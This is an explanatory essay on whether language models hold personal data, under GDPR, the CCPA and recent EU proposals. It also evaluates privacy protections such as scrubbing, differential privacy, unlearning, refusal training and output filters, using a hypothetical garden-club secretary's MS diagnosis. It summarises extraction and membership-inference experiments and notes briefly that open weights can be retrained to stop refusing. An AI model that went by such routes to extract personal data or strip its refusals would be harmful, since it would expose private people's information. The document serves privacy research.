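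According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026), the EDPB's later draft guidelines on anonymisation allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, because organisations have different means of identifying people. If authorities applied this to language models, the same weights could count as personal data for one holder but not for another. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

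If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect this. If the model still holds personal data, authorities decide case by case how far the original breach affects its later use. A second company that deploys the model is expected to have checked whether the developer built it lawfully.

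### Counting generalised output

Nolte and colleagues go further than the EDPB, arguing that some models are themselves personal data because models output training data "verbatim or in generalized form". They count knowledge of a fact as a weaker form of memorisation, so a paraphrase of Varnham's diagnosis would be evidence that the model holds the diagnosis.

They give four replies to the Hamburg and Danish authorities:

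- The format doesn't matter. A JPEG photo can be personal data, though nobody could recognise a face by reading the file's code.
- A user can ask a model about a named person, which isn't possible with a statistical report.
- Data doesn't have to be accurate to be personal. A blurred photo or a partly wrong description may still identify someone.
- An experiment with GPT-J-6B suggests that specific facts are stored in the weights. They used an editing tool to change the model's answer to a question about the US president's last name from "Trump" to "Macron", while its answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same.

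The first three replies are strong. The experiment is good evidence that weights can contain a link between a person and a fact, but it concerned a US president, who appears on a huge number of web pages. It is little evidence of whether weights contain such a link for a garden club secretary who appears on one page.

Generalised output may also contain personal data that the model does not hold. If a model suggests MS after reading Varnham's forum post, the reply is personal data, but the model may only have inferred it. Nolte and colleagues accept that output can contain personal data from the prompt, as when someone asks a model to check the spelling of a CV. A correct guess about someone is harder to distinguish from recall, because doing so requires a comparison with people outside the training data.

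The EDPB's test doesn't clearly require this comparison. Its second condition concerns data about people whose information was in the training set, but the board doesn't say that the particular fact must have come from the training set. The board also includes data that is inaccurate because a model inferred it statistically. On a literal reading, a correct guess about Varnham could count against a claim that the model is anonymous.

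The board's opinion puts the burden of proof on companies. If an authority can't confirm that a company's measures to anonymise its model were effective, the authority may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Nolte and colleagues take the opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data are personal data, though it doesn't quite say this.

If a model holds personal data, it is unclear how a company could tell Varnham what the model holds about her. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the company could query the model with a set of prompts, or ask her to propose some. It would have to explain that the results were approximate and might include invented details. They acknowledge that erasure is also technically difficult, but argue that this doesn't remove the legal right to it. Their reading of the law is sound, but the right is less useful to her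 if companies can't yet carry it out reliably.

### The argument against the database analogy

Stout argues that regulators are wrong to treat a language model like a database, because a model has no records that someone can look up. He concludes that the law should focus on what a model outputs and how people use it.

Most of his legal argument concerns US federal law, which has separate privacy statutes for particular industries and kinds of information. The health privacy law HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health plans, clearinghouses and businesses that work for them. Varnham's doctor could therefore break the law by disclosing her diagnosis, but HIPAA ordinarily wouldn't apply if the garden club disclosed it, or if a company did so through a general chatbot trained on the club's notice.

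The Fair Credit Reporting Act might help her in some cases. It covers companies that regularly compile information about people for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. If a company used a model to write reports on job applicants, the Act's rules on accuracy and permitted purposes could apply. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices, but it must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Stout argues that weights alone can't cause such an injury, because any harm depends on an output. He accepts that rewording can disclose personal information, so a paraphrase could be such an output.

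The objection to the database analogy is weaker in Europe, because a model doesn't have to resemble a database to fall under the GDPR. The regulation covers any automated processing of personal data, and only manual records need to be part of a structured filing system to be covered. Stout and Nolte et al. can therefore both be largely right about the laws they discuss. Stout's warning that an invented statement isn't proof of stored data applies in both legal systems.

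Copyright law raises a similar question about what a model contains. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights organisation, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that having those lyrics in the weights counted as reproduction under copyright law. The ruling weakens the claim that weights are too abstract to contain anything in law, but it doesn't decide what counts as personal data. Copyright protects the way a text expresses something, while data protection law covers the information itself. A sentence that restates Varnham's diagnosis in new words would probably not infringe the garden club's copyright, but it would still be personal data about her.

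### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. These rules matter for chatbots because a false statement about a real person is still personal data. If a chatbot says that Varnham has epilepsy, the statement relates to her even though it appeared nowhere in the training data.

In March 2025, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The crime was invented, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

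By the time of the complaint, a newer version of ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer, but the group argued that the false information might remain in the model. Under Hamburg's view, the man's rights would cover only the output, so a company that had stopped the false answers would have little left to correct. His right to correction could extend to the weights under the view of Nolte and colleagues.

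The model may never have stored the accusation, though. It could have reproduced the man's home town and family details from memorised data and generated the crime while producing the answer. Then there would be no false record to erase, only a tendency to produce such stories about him. Stout would treat this as a problem of accuracy or defamation, and he argues that calling it a leak of training data would push developers to suppress useful abilities. His distinction between causes is reasonable, but the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to the output whatever its cause.

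### Information that is already public

The GDPR still covers personal data after it is published. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft the board adopted for public consultation in July, confirms that the law applies when companies collect personal data from public websites to train models. Companies often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. To do so, they must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

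Publication does affect this last step. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, authorities should consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether the data was public, where the company found it, and whether people knew it was online. This is close to contextual integrity. If Varnham's friend wrote the notice without telling her, she could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it.

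Her diagnosis also has extra protection because the GDPR treats health data as a special category, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", but the EU's Court of Justice requires a clear and deliberate act by that person. A notice the club wrote would not normally meet this condition.

The court has also ruled that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items at the time, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Read strictly, this could rule out most web scraping. The EDPB's draft guidelines suggest a way to avoid this result. An earlier ruling on search engines might also cover small amounts of sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, if the company takes measures both to avoid collecting it and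 to prevent its dissemination. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the notice would be a weak measure against dissemination.

The California Consumer Privacy Act takes a different approach, as the text of the two laws shows.

| | GDPR | California Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is already public | Covered | Excluded if it meets the statute's definition of "publicly available" |
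| Trained models | Not mentioned, so authorities apply the general definition of personal data | Can contain personal information if they are able to output it |
| Right to deletion | Can cover data from any source, with exceptions | Covers information that a business collected from the person |

Since January 2025, California's statute has provided that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This wording doesn't require an exact copy, so a model that can disclose a fact only in paraphrase seems to qualify. California's law is more explicit on this point than the GDPR and directly contradicts Hamburg's view.

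But the exclusion for public information covers much of what models learn from the web. It applies to government records and to information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. It also applies to information the person shared with someone who then made it available, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. Truthful information on a matter of public concern is excluded too, if the business obtained it lawfully.

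Suppose Varnham lived in California. If she told her friends on the committee about her diagnosis without asking them to keep it private, the notice would probably count as publicly available, and the statute wouldn't protect the diagnosis even though it concerns her health. If she told them in confidence, she could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. A company that scraped the notice couldn't tell which had happened. Even if she won that argument, the right to deletion would be little use to her, because the company got the information from the club's website, not from her.

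### Where the law stands in December 2026

On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on the changes they want to make to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information wouldn't necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition. Under their position, the same basic rule would still apply to arguments about what a model holds.

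The member states also approved a new Article 88bis. It would let companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they develop or operate an AI model (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already rely on this basis, but its use for training has been disputed. People would keep a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

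Critics think the change goes much further. The group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". The group is correct that the right to object isn't a new protection. That right is also of limited use to someone like Varnham, who may not know that a company has her data.

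Whether a trained model holds personal data is a separate question from whether training it was lawful. The Commission's original proposal assumed that models sometimes do hold such data. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* quotes an introductory passage from the proposal saying that personal data may be "retained in the AI system or the AI model". CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the proposed rules on sensitive data, which would require companies to remove such data if they find it in a model.

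If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the company would have to protect the data in other ways. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation that this includes preventing the data from "being used to infer outputs". That wording would cover paraphrase, so a company that knew its model had memorised Varnham's diagnosis would have to stop the model from using it in any answer, not just from repeating the notice.

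None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission. Until that text becomes law, the current GDPR applies, along with the EDPB's 2024 opinion on how to interpret it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has particular influence over how the law works in practice, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the commission supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss their plans with the commission, which tries to change a product's design before any processing begins.

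The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) gives an example of this approach. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. On 4 December, the regulator announced that they had agreed not to, and said such training doesn't comply with the GDPR. It also said that companies may use health data and other special categories of data for training only if they fully comply with the law.

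The agreement could protect people who have never used an AI agent. Suppose Varnham emailed her diagnosis to a friend whose inbox was connected to an agent. Without the agreement, a company might have trained a model on the email without Varnham knowing the agent existed. If the companies keep their word, her diagnosis won't enter a model this way, and nobody will have to decide whether the weights contain it. The agreement covers only the use of data for training, so it doesn't help with information that models have already learned from the public web.

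Italy's case against OpenAI was also mainly about how the company handled data. In December 2024, the Italian data protection authority announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The authority also found that OpenAI had failed to give people enough information, report a data breach to the authority, and check users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. A company can break all of these rules whether or not its finished model holds personal data.

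## Which protections work when the wording changes

Developers can try to keep Ilse Varnham's diagnosis out of a chatbot's answers by changing the text before training, limiting what the model learns during training, or altering the finished model and checking its output. Most tests of these protections look for exact strings, so a protection can do very well and still let a model disclose her illness in other words.

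### Removing names and numbers before training

Scrubbing means finding identifiers in the training text and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. Search patterns can find phone numbers, but names require a tagger, a model that labels words as people, places, organisations and so on. A scrubber that covers people, places and phone numbers but not organisations would turn the garden club's notice into this:

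> The Pell Harbor Garden Club will not meet in March. Our secretary, [NAME] of [PLACE], has begun treatment for multiple sclerosis. To send a card or offer her a lift to the clinic, call [PHONE].

A model can't learn Varnham's number from this version, but it can still learn that the club's secretary has MS, which is enough to identify her. Removing the club's name would help, though no list of categories covers every detail that could identify someone. For example, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that no publicly available tagger recognises a description of a person's appearance.

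Taggers also miss some of the identifiers they are built to find. Lukas and colleagues cite results on clinical records in which modern taggers found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. If ten pages each name Varnham once, and a tagger has an independent 3% chance of missing each mention, the chance that it misses at least one is about 26%.

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court cases, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They extracted 23% of the identifiers from a model trained on the original court cases by generating about four million tokens. When they masked the identifiers with two taggers before training, they extracted 0%. This figure may understate the leakage, because the same taggers also determined what counted as an identifier. Any name the taggers missed would stay in the training data, but the researchers wouldn't count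 it as a leak if the model produced it.

The scrubbed model had also memorised much of the remaining text. A membership inference attack scored 0.82 against it and 0.96 against the model trained on the original cases, where 0.5 is chance.

In an October 2026 comparison, Zhao and colleagues planted a made-up drug name in each of 100 invented medical records. The scrubber left these names in place because a drug name isn't an identifier. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models each original record up to the drug name and ranked that name by probability among 6,301 candidates. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the planted name ranked first for 87% of patients with scrubbing and 86% without any protection.

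An attacker would need most of the patient's record to use this method. Someone who knew only the name should have a harder time, since scrubbing removes the name from the training text. Zhao and colleagues also asked about each drug using the patient's name, and found little protection there either. But the questions gave the drug's first letter, so the model may have recalled a drug name without linking it to the patient.

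### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated documents works well against exact recall. Lukas and colleagues found that an identifier occurring twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. In the medical records, Qwen had a 99% chance of producing a drug name when its training data held 64 copies of the record, and a 16% chance when it held one. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the chance fell from 69% with 64 copies to about one in 37,000 with one. The two groups of records contained different drug names, so some of the difference may come from the names themselves.

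Qwen's 16% also shows that removing duplicates does not guarantee protection, at least in fine-tuning, where the model went through the data twice. Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies differing by only a few words add almost as much to memorisation as exact copies do, and software that looks for exact duplicates misses them.

The method does not address pages that describe the same person independently, although in the biography experiments this kind of variety helped models most in learning to answer questions about a person.

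### Rewriting documents to drop distinctive details

A developer can also have a language model rewrite every document before training. Zhao and colleagues tried two instructions. One asked for a paraphrase that kept every medical fact. The other, which they call privacy-aware rewriting, asked the model to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and to leave common clinical information alone. In one example, the model changed the patient's name, age, address and social security number and removed a made-up drug, but kept the mentions of prediabetes and anaemia.

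| Protection | Planted drug ranked first, Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Planted drug ranked first, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish, a loss that discourages copying | 53% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 0% | 0% |

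With ordinary paraphrasing, part of the fall from 86% to 12% may come from a mismatch in wording between the test prompts and the training text. The prompts used the original records, whose wording the model had never seen. The instruction for paraphrasing was to keep every medical fact, including the drug, so most of the secrets were probably still in the training text, and a differently worded question might recover more of them.

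Privacy-aware rewriting is more promising because it removes the link between the person and the fact. If the rewritten notice says that Joan Ferris of Alder Cove has MS, the model can't learn from it that Varnham does, so it can't restate that fact. The rewriter's quality matters a great deal, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen model shows.

Privacy-aware rewriting has no formal guarantee, and averages can hide individual failures. After GPT-5.5's rewriting, Qwen had a 0.5% chance of producing one of the drug names that appeared in 16 copies, while the chance for the next most exposed name was about one in 100 billion. Made-up drug names are also easy to recognise as unusual, whereas a rewriter might consider MS and a garden club ordinary and leave them together, even though the combination could identify someone.

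If many pages describe the same person, the rewriter has to succeed on all of them. It would also have to distinguish private people from public figures, because a model trained on fictional details about a prime minister would learn falsehoods. Running a strong model over trillions of tokens of web text would be expensive, so the approach currently suits small, sensitive datasets better.

### How removing one person's data can expose another's

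A company whose model gives out certain email addresses might delete them from the training data and retrain the model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that the new model can then give out addresses that the old one didn't.

Researchers inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on it. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text, removed every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the remaining text. The same prompts then produced new addresses. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

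Chance differences between training runs don't explain this. The researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data, and these always revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. The original model had given the newly exposed addresses relatively high probabilities, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

Adding people's data can have a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. With sampling, the model trained on all of them gave out 283, while the one trained on half gave out 57. Extraction of addresses that were in the data from the beginning rose by a factor of up to about 7.5. Overlapping names seem to be an important cause. The researchers examined 177 addresses that became extractable only some time after the model had seen them. When they removed later training text containing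 matching names, only 10 of these addresses still became extractable.

Some of this may be better guessing, since a model that sees more addresses also learns how people usually form them, but the result is the same for the person whose address comes out. It is therefore worth repeating the whole test after each removal, instead of checking only that the deleted addresses are gone. The experiments counted exact addresses, so they don't show whether removing one person's diagnosis could make a model more likely to restate someone else's.

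### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let $M$ be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

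A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny extra allowance. To provide this protection, the training program calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total.

The definition covers every possible outcome, so $O$ can be the event that the chatbot discloses Varnham's diagnosis, whether word for word or in paraphrase. Suppose a model trained without the notice would guess MS in one reply out of 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding the notice to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus $\delta$. The chance of at least one disclosure in 10,000 tries can likewise rise by at most a factor of about 2.7, plus $\delta$. These limits still hold after further training, such as the reinforcement learning that revived recall of Enron addresses, as long as the new data doesn't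 contain the notice.

But the limit applies to a single record, and Varnham may appear in several. If $k$ documents mention her illness, removing them one at a time takes $k$ steps, and each step can change the probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. The limit for all $k$ documents is therefore $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same starting chance of one in 1,000, and ignores $\delta$, which also grows with $k$.

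| Documents about her illness | Largest possible increase | Highest chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 times | 2% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 10 | About 22,000 times | No limit |

With ten documents, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability that the model will disclose the diagnosis, though the model may not disclose it.

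A developer could restore the guarantee by treating everything about one person as a single record. This is feasible when each user has an account, but nobody has a list of all the web pages that mention Varnham. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an address that circulates by email within a group. The address isn't public, but it appears in many records, so a differentially private model may still leak it.

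Their experiments fit this account. With $\varepsilon = 8$ for each record, the share of identifiers they could extract fell from 23% to about 3% for the court-case model and from 13.6% to 6.5% for the healthcare-review model. The unprotected models sometimes leaked identifiers that occurred only once, but the protected models never did.

Zhao and colleagues also used $\varepsilon = 8$, and the models' chance of producing a planted drug name stayed as low as before fine-tuning, even with 64 copies. The formal limit for 64 copies is too weak to be meaningful, so the actual protection can be much better than the guarantee. Made-up drug names are harder to guess than people's names, which may partly explain why Lukas and colleagues found more leakage.

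### What VaultGemma protects

Google trained VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate sequence. For a page repeated seven times, the factor by which the guarantee allows training on that page to change the probability of an output rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million.

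In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. VaultGemma should therefore protect Varnham if the notice is the only text about her illness, but not if several newspapers have covered it.

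VaultGemma's developers gave the model the first half of about a million 100-token training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated passages, where the model's differential privacy guarantee is weakest. Google hasn't released VaultGemma's training data, so they used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

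These results suggest that differential privacy reduces exact recall of common text by only about 30%, at least with these settings. They don't contradict Google's results, because most randomly chosen passages are much rarer.

The protection also makes the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters scored 40%. The models differ in other ways, but some loss of knowledge is hard to avoid because the limit on what the model learns from one page about Varnham also applies to one page about a rare beetle.

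### Losses that discourage copying

Goldfish leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested left out about a quarter of the tokens and chose them according to the preceding text, so identical copies had the same gaps. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess the token at each gap, and its output usually departs from the original.

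Leaving tokens out of the loss works much better for long passages than for short facts. If each token has an independent 75% chance of staying in the loss, the chance that every token stays in is less than one in a million for a 50-token passage, but 42% for a three-token fact. That may explain why Qwen still ranked the planted drug name first for 53% of patients, even though Goldfish levelled off as the number of copies rose. Pages that word a fact differently would also usually have their gaps in different places, so the model could learn the whole fact by combining them.

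ParaPO, which trains a finished model to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages, leaves the facts in place by design. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly target the reproduction of content in other words and doesn't fully address privacy risks. It also seems to hide the original wording without erasing it. In one version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) specified whether copying was allowed. When it was, the model recalled famous quotations in 27.5% of cases, compared with 28% before ParaPO training.

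### Unlearning

The most reliable way to make a model forget a document is to retrain it without that document, but this is too expensive to do after every request. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One simple method reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to forget.

Such methods can work well on the text they target. Chen and colleagues used two of them to make Llama 3.1 8B forget a collection of books. The share of book passages that the model closely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 0.4% with one method and to zero with the other. For web passages, the share fell only from 33.4% to about 28%.

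These are still tests of exact recall. If a company used unlearning to remove the garden club's notice from a model, it should also ask the model whether Varnham has any health problems, who the club's secretary is and how she is doing, and what the club's recent news was. It should ask in several languages and compare the answers with those about invented people. If the model couldn't complete the notice, that would be only weak evidence that it no longer linked her name to her illness. Even for verbatim recall, Huang, Yang and Potts found in stress tests that unlearning methods often failed to remove memorised passages and made the model worse at writing.

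In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared several protections on German hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned Llama models to write follow-up plans, then prompted them with the 50 tokens before a person's name and the name's first character. The unlearning method trained the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of unwanted names. Preference training taught the model to favour text with the personal data masked. The table shows how many names each model reproduced under greedy decoding.

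| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91 | 57 | 48 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 30 | 23 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 31 | 37 | 51 |
| Preference training | 31 | 26 | 3 |

The summaries were private, so the original models in the first row had almost certainly never seen them, yet the largest still produced 83 correct names. Many hits in the table must therefore be guesses, perhaps based on common German names or names earlier in the text. The figure of 91 is also unusually high. Over several training runs, the smallest model averaged 46 after ordinary fine-tuning, 27 with differential privacy, 29 with unlearning and 31 with preference training.

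Szep and colleagues applied unlearning to a fifth of the names and tested the model on other names to see whether the effect spread, so their result doesn't measure whether unlearning removes the names it targets. They took all their prompts from the original summaries and looked for exact names, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the methods would stop a model from linking a patient to a diagnosis in conversation.

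### Suppressing identifiers inside the model

Some researchers try to find and reduce the activity in a model that produces personal data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, and look for a feature that is active around names or phone numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this in three models with eight to nine billion parameters. They tested four kinds of personal data at three layers of each model, for a total of 36 cases.

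In 17 cases, changing the chosen feature made the correct identifier noticeably less probable, which is the usual measure of success. But any large enough disturbance might do that, so the researchers also made random changes of the same size and checked whether the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking. Only one case, involving names in a Llama model, passed all the checks. The change in that case lowered scores on three tests of knowledge by at most one percentage point, while scores fell by 12 to 34 points in two cases that failed the checks.

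The successful change worked with nine prompt formats, including Korean and a short narrative, which is useful evidence about reworded prompts. But every output tested was an exact identifier, and there may be no single feature for everything that would reveal Varnham's illness.

### Teaching a model to refuse

In principle, refusal training can protect facts in any wording, because the model can learn to recognise what a user is asking for. The preference training in the hospital experiment is closely related, since it came with a standing instruction to withhold personal data. It reduced the number of names the eight-billion-parameter model gave correctly from 48 to 3, and from 226 to 14 when the researchers sampled each prompt 32 times. The model's score on its medical task fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.70.

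A refusal depends on the model detecting that an answer would disclose something. This is easier with "What illness does Ilse Varnham have?" than with "Would Ilse Varnham be able to run the plant sale on her own?", where a helpful reply might mention her treatment. Masking names in the training data could also leave "the club's secretary has MS" unchanged, because it contains no name.

Refusal training does not guarantee that memorised personal data is gone from the weights, and further training can make any that remains easier to extract, as the Enron experiment showed. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

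### Filtering answers and asking for removal

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. Filters for exact copies let paraphrases through, as the experiments with GPT-Neo and Copilot showed, but a filter can also use a language model to judge whether an answer reveals private information, such as a private person's health. Unlike protections that act on training, this works whether the chatbot recalled the diagnosis, found it on the web or guessed it. The filter can still miss a disclosure if the model fails to identify "the secretary of the Pell Harbor Garden Club" as a private person, or to infer that regular lifts to a clinic suggest an illness. If the filter is too strict, it will also block answers to a club member who wants to offer a lift.

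People can ask some companies to keep their personal information out of a chatbot's responses. For ChatGPT, they submit the request through OpenAI's privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, privacy laws such as the GDPR may entitle someone to have information left out if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as warning that a request "does not guarantee" removal, because the company also weighs the public's interest in the information.

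Anthropic accepts privacy requests about personal data in its training data, including data from public websites. Its notice on model training also describes the rights of people who aren't registered users, which would matter to Varnham if she had never used Claude. An archived version of its privacy policy lets people request correction of inaccurate personal data in the model's output.

How much such a request protects her depends on what the company does with it. OpenAI's procedure concerns responses, so the company could grant a request without changing the model's weights. Blocking answers that contain Varnham's name would stop most paraphrases about her but miss those that identify her only by role. Deleting the notice from a training dataset would affect only models the company trains afterwards, and they could still learn of her illness from other pages. A chatbot with web search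 could find the notice while it is online, so Varnham would also need to ask the garden club to take it down.

| Protection | Exact strings | Restated facts | People described on many pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Removes most identifiers but misses some | Leaves the fact, often with clues to the person | Each page is another chance to miss a name |
| Removing duplicates | Greatly reduces recall of repeated text | Little direct protection | Leaves independently written pages |
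| Privacy-aware rewriting | Strong in tests on medical records | Strong if it breaks the link between person and fact | Has to succeed on every page |
| Differential privacy | Strong for text that occurs once | The same limit as for exact strings | The guarantee weakens rapidly with each page |
| Goldfish and ParaPO | Reduce copying of long passages | Little or none | Little or none |
| Unlearning | Can work on the targeted text | Needs testing with reworded questions | Has to cover the fact, not just one page |
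| Suppressing features | Passed strict checks in 1 of 36 cases | Untested | Untested |
| Refusal training | Can work for recognisable requests | Can fail on indirect questions | Can work, but the facts stay in the weights |
| Exact-match output filter | Works unless the format changes | None | None |
| Output filter that judges meaning | Can work | Can work, depending on the judge | Can work, if it recognises the person |
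| Removal request | Depends on what the company does | Depends on whether it blocks the fact or only some wordings | Has to cover other pages and web search |
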